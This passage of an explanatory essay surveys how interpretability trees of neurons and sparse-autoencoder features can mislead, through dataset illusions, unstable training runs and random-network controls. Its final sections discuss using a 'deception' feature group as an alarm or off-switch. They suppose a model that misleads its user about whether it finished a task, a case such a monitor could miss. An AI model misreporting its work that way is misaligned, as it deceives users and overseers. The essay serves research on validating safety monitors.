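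Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced the correct concept with a real broader category instead of using random additions. Labels that are too broad are especially harmful in a tree because they make a parent look more abstract than its children. F1 passes both checks but still isn't sufficient, because it gives a high score to the label "days or code" if a merged group covers both.

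Tests that generate new inputs from a label, such as that of Ji and colleagues, have the opposite weakness and favour labels that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues found. But Ji and colleagues also use a safeguard that would be useful for trees. Before labelling a neuron, they divide its 99th-percentile activation by its median activation, and if the ratio is too low, they treat the neuron as having no clear function. If applied to merged groups, this rule would leave some of them unnamed, probably including most of those near the root, which respond to nearly everything.

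### A different collection of text

A label can work well on one collection of text and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) when they tried to confirm their own early results. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences that activated it most in a given collection.

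On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A tree built from Quora questions could therefore group this neuron with others for music, a tree built from Wikipedia could group it with neurons for wars and dates, and both trees might look convincing.

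Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. They saw patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, so these looked just as meaningful as neurons. At least one annotator also saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, although both did in only four.

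Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences has its own region. The sentences farthest along a direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whatever the direction represents.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top inputs of many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Clustering neurons by the overlap between their top inputs could therefore make unrelated neurons siblings. Removing these sentences wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

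Other neurons may not behave this way. The "neurons" in this study are entries of the running vector in BERT's last layer. As explained in the first section, there is little reason to expect such entries to be meaningful units.

Some patterns also held across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed it in all four. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show it in one collection and almost none would in all four.

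SAEs also depend on their training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some SAEs on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on varied activations had better label scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but those trained on random activations generally preserved the language model's predictions better. The choice of training data can therefore raise an SAE's label score without making the SAE more faithful to the model.

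Splitting one collection of documents in half, as in the test described earlier, doesn't protect against this illusion, because both halves have the same peculiarities. The labels also need testing on a second collection.

### A different training run

The features an SAE learns depend on the random numbers it starts training from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors, which are the directions that features add to the reconstruction. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

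Only 42% of the features were shared between the two SAEs. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some features that were not shared still had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, detected abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

The problem is worse for trees, because a merge can't reappear unless all of its members do. If each feature had a 42% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, a given pair would reappear 18% of the time, and a group of seven features, one for each day of the week, would reappear 0.2% of the time. Related features probably don't reappear independently, so the real figures could be much higher.

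Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting numbers, and counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors alone were similar enough. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Switching off unstable features changed GPT-2's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

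Although individual unstable features differ between runs, together they cover much the same region of activation space. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because there are many ways to divide a plane into directions.

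The days of the week, which GPT-2 arranges in a circle, could be a similar case. One run might produce a feature for each day, and another might produce features that each cover two neighbouring days. The parent concept, which covers the whole circle, could then be more reproducible than its children. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't build trees, so nobody has checked this.

Small SAEs can also be stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. This suggests that the broad groups at the top of a tree may be stable too, but an SAE with 15 features is unlikely to have a separate feature for each weekday.

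Training SAEs on more data makes their features more reproducible, but some remain unstable. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features were close matches, and with 50 million, 29% were. Yet the SAEs trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that features will reappear. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

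A tree depends on the individual SAE features because they are its leaves, but some other uses of SAEs don't. For example, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports nearly identical overall measurements from SAEs with three different random starts.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Any meaning that a method finds in an untrained network can't have come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for such meaning in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations. A language model labelled 100 features per SAE and used the labels to predict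 which tokens activated each feature.

In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In another control, every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the network never received the same input for "Monday" twice. Label scores then fell to about chance.

Many of the labels may describe only the text, so they can be correct without being evidence of anything the network has learned. Random weights still respond consistently to a repeated token, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "Monday" in a network that has learned nothing about days.

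Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of trained networks were active on a wider range of tokens, while most features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers. Features from a random network can therefore serve as the leaves of a tree, but broader parents should be harder to find among them.

Clustering might still produce plausible parents. One of the random versions kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. These vectors probably place "Monday" close to "Tuesday", so a tree from that network could have a weekday parent even though the layers above the embeddings had learned nothing. Comparing this tree with one from a network whose embeddings are also random would show how much of the parent came from the embeddings.

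Other results limit how far this failure generalises. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in their smaller models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, few features reappeared between runs, even though label scores could be high. Retraining the SAE and checking whether its features reappear can therefore reveal a problem that is not visible in the label scores.

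*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features without using an SAE. As a control, it ran the same tests on models with random weights. None of the 175 features it tested for reached the required score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. A search without a prepared list found one candidate in 600 attempts across the three models, and its tokens, which included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", shared no meaning. The control used only one set of random weights per model.

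The randomness can be in the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on normal language models but fixed some of the SAE's weights at random values, or let them move only a limited distance. These SAEs had a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. At making targeted changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

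The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value.

The paper's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. It combined 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, into vectors of 100 numbers. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while lacking the rare features that a detailed tree needs as leaves.

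*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using randomized networks as controls in a permutation test. For a tree, such a test should compare the held-out scores of the parents' labels between the trained and randomized networks, since leaves can get good labels even in a random network.

### Acting on a group named "deception"

A wrong label does the most harm when someone relies on it. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that SAEs might let researchers check that "a model will never lie". An engineer might rely on a tree's parent group named "deception" by switching the group off or setting an alarm that sounds when it is active.

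The group may respond to text about deception without contributing to deceptive behaviour by the model. If the tree was built from novels and news, the inputs that activate the group are probably about people who lie. A model that misleads its user about whether it finished a task may do so without writing about lying. An alarm based on the group would then miss the deception, yet it would go off when a user asked for help with a crime story.

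The group could also have the right meaning but leave out relevant neurons and include unrelated ones. Suppose 200 neurons contribute to deceptive answers, and the group contains 90 of them along with 30 neurons that do other things. Switching off the group disables the 30 unrelated neurons and leaves 110 of the relevant ones active. Those 110 may be enough for the model to deceive, just as the vowel group of Shilov and colleagues could function without any single one of its neurons.

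Good results from similar interventions wouldn't settle whether merged groups form broader concepts. Ghosh and colleagues ran eight kinds of evaluation, and the one most sensitive to the SAE's design and training data was unlearning, which suppresses knowledge of one subject while trying to preserve the rest. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an edit can succeed with a partly random SAE, whose features aren't fully trained.

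Researchers also disagree about how to interpret some interventions. Makelov et al. (2023) claim that replacing part of a model's activations can produce an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations Makelov et al. accept, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated the method.

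Before relying on the alarm, the engineer would need cases where other evidence establishes that the model deceived someone, honest answers on the same subjects, and ordinary text about lying. With these, they could measure how many deceptive answers the group misses and how often honest ones trigger it. They would need to measure false alarms in ordinary use, where deception may be rare, rather than on a balanced test set.

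If the engineer switches the group off, they should measure how much deceptive behaviour falls compared with switching off matched groups. They should also train a classifier on the remaining neurons to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. If it succeeds, relevant information remains outside the group, although the model may not use it. The engineer should also test whether the model has become worse at other tasks, especially related ones such as recognising a scam or writing dialogue for a dishonest character. They should repeat these tests in new situations and, if the leaves are SAE features, with retrained SAEs.

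### What to report about a neuron tree

Anyone who publishes a tree should give enough detail for others to rebuild it and judge its parents. For an invented tree of neurons that includes a weekday group, the main items could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| **Units and distance** | MLP neurons in layer 8; 1 minus the correlation of average activations over 200-token passages |
| **Linkage and cut** | average linkage; all merges below a height of 0.6 |
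| **Data** | 20,000 encyclopedia articles to build the tree; 20,000 forum posts to test it |
| **Stability** | the exact weekday group in 83% of trees from resampled articles; average best overlap of 0.94 |
| **Controls** | 999 unions matched for size, layer and firing rate, some of them near misses; the same procedure on 19 randomized networks |
| **Label scores** | F1 on forum posts at natural frequencies; the share of merges labelled "no pattern" |
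| **Causal tests** | effects on the names of days, related words and unrelated tasks, compared with matched groups |
| **Choice of examples** | 20 merges picked at random from all 240, plus the three best, marked as such |

A tree of SAE features also needs results from several training runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three useful figures for each pair of runs: the average similarity between a feature and its closest match, the share of features whose closest match has a similarity above 0.7, and the share that pass the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. Results for a tree should also include the share of parent groups that reappear with the same children, because stable features can still merge differently from run to run.

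Researchers often leave out how they chose their examples, though this is easy to report. To judge the hand-picked trees of Shafran and colleagues, for example, a reader would need to know how large a pool they came from and how many of the parents in that pool made sense.
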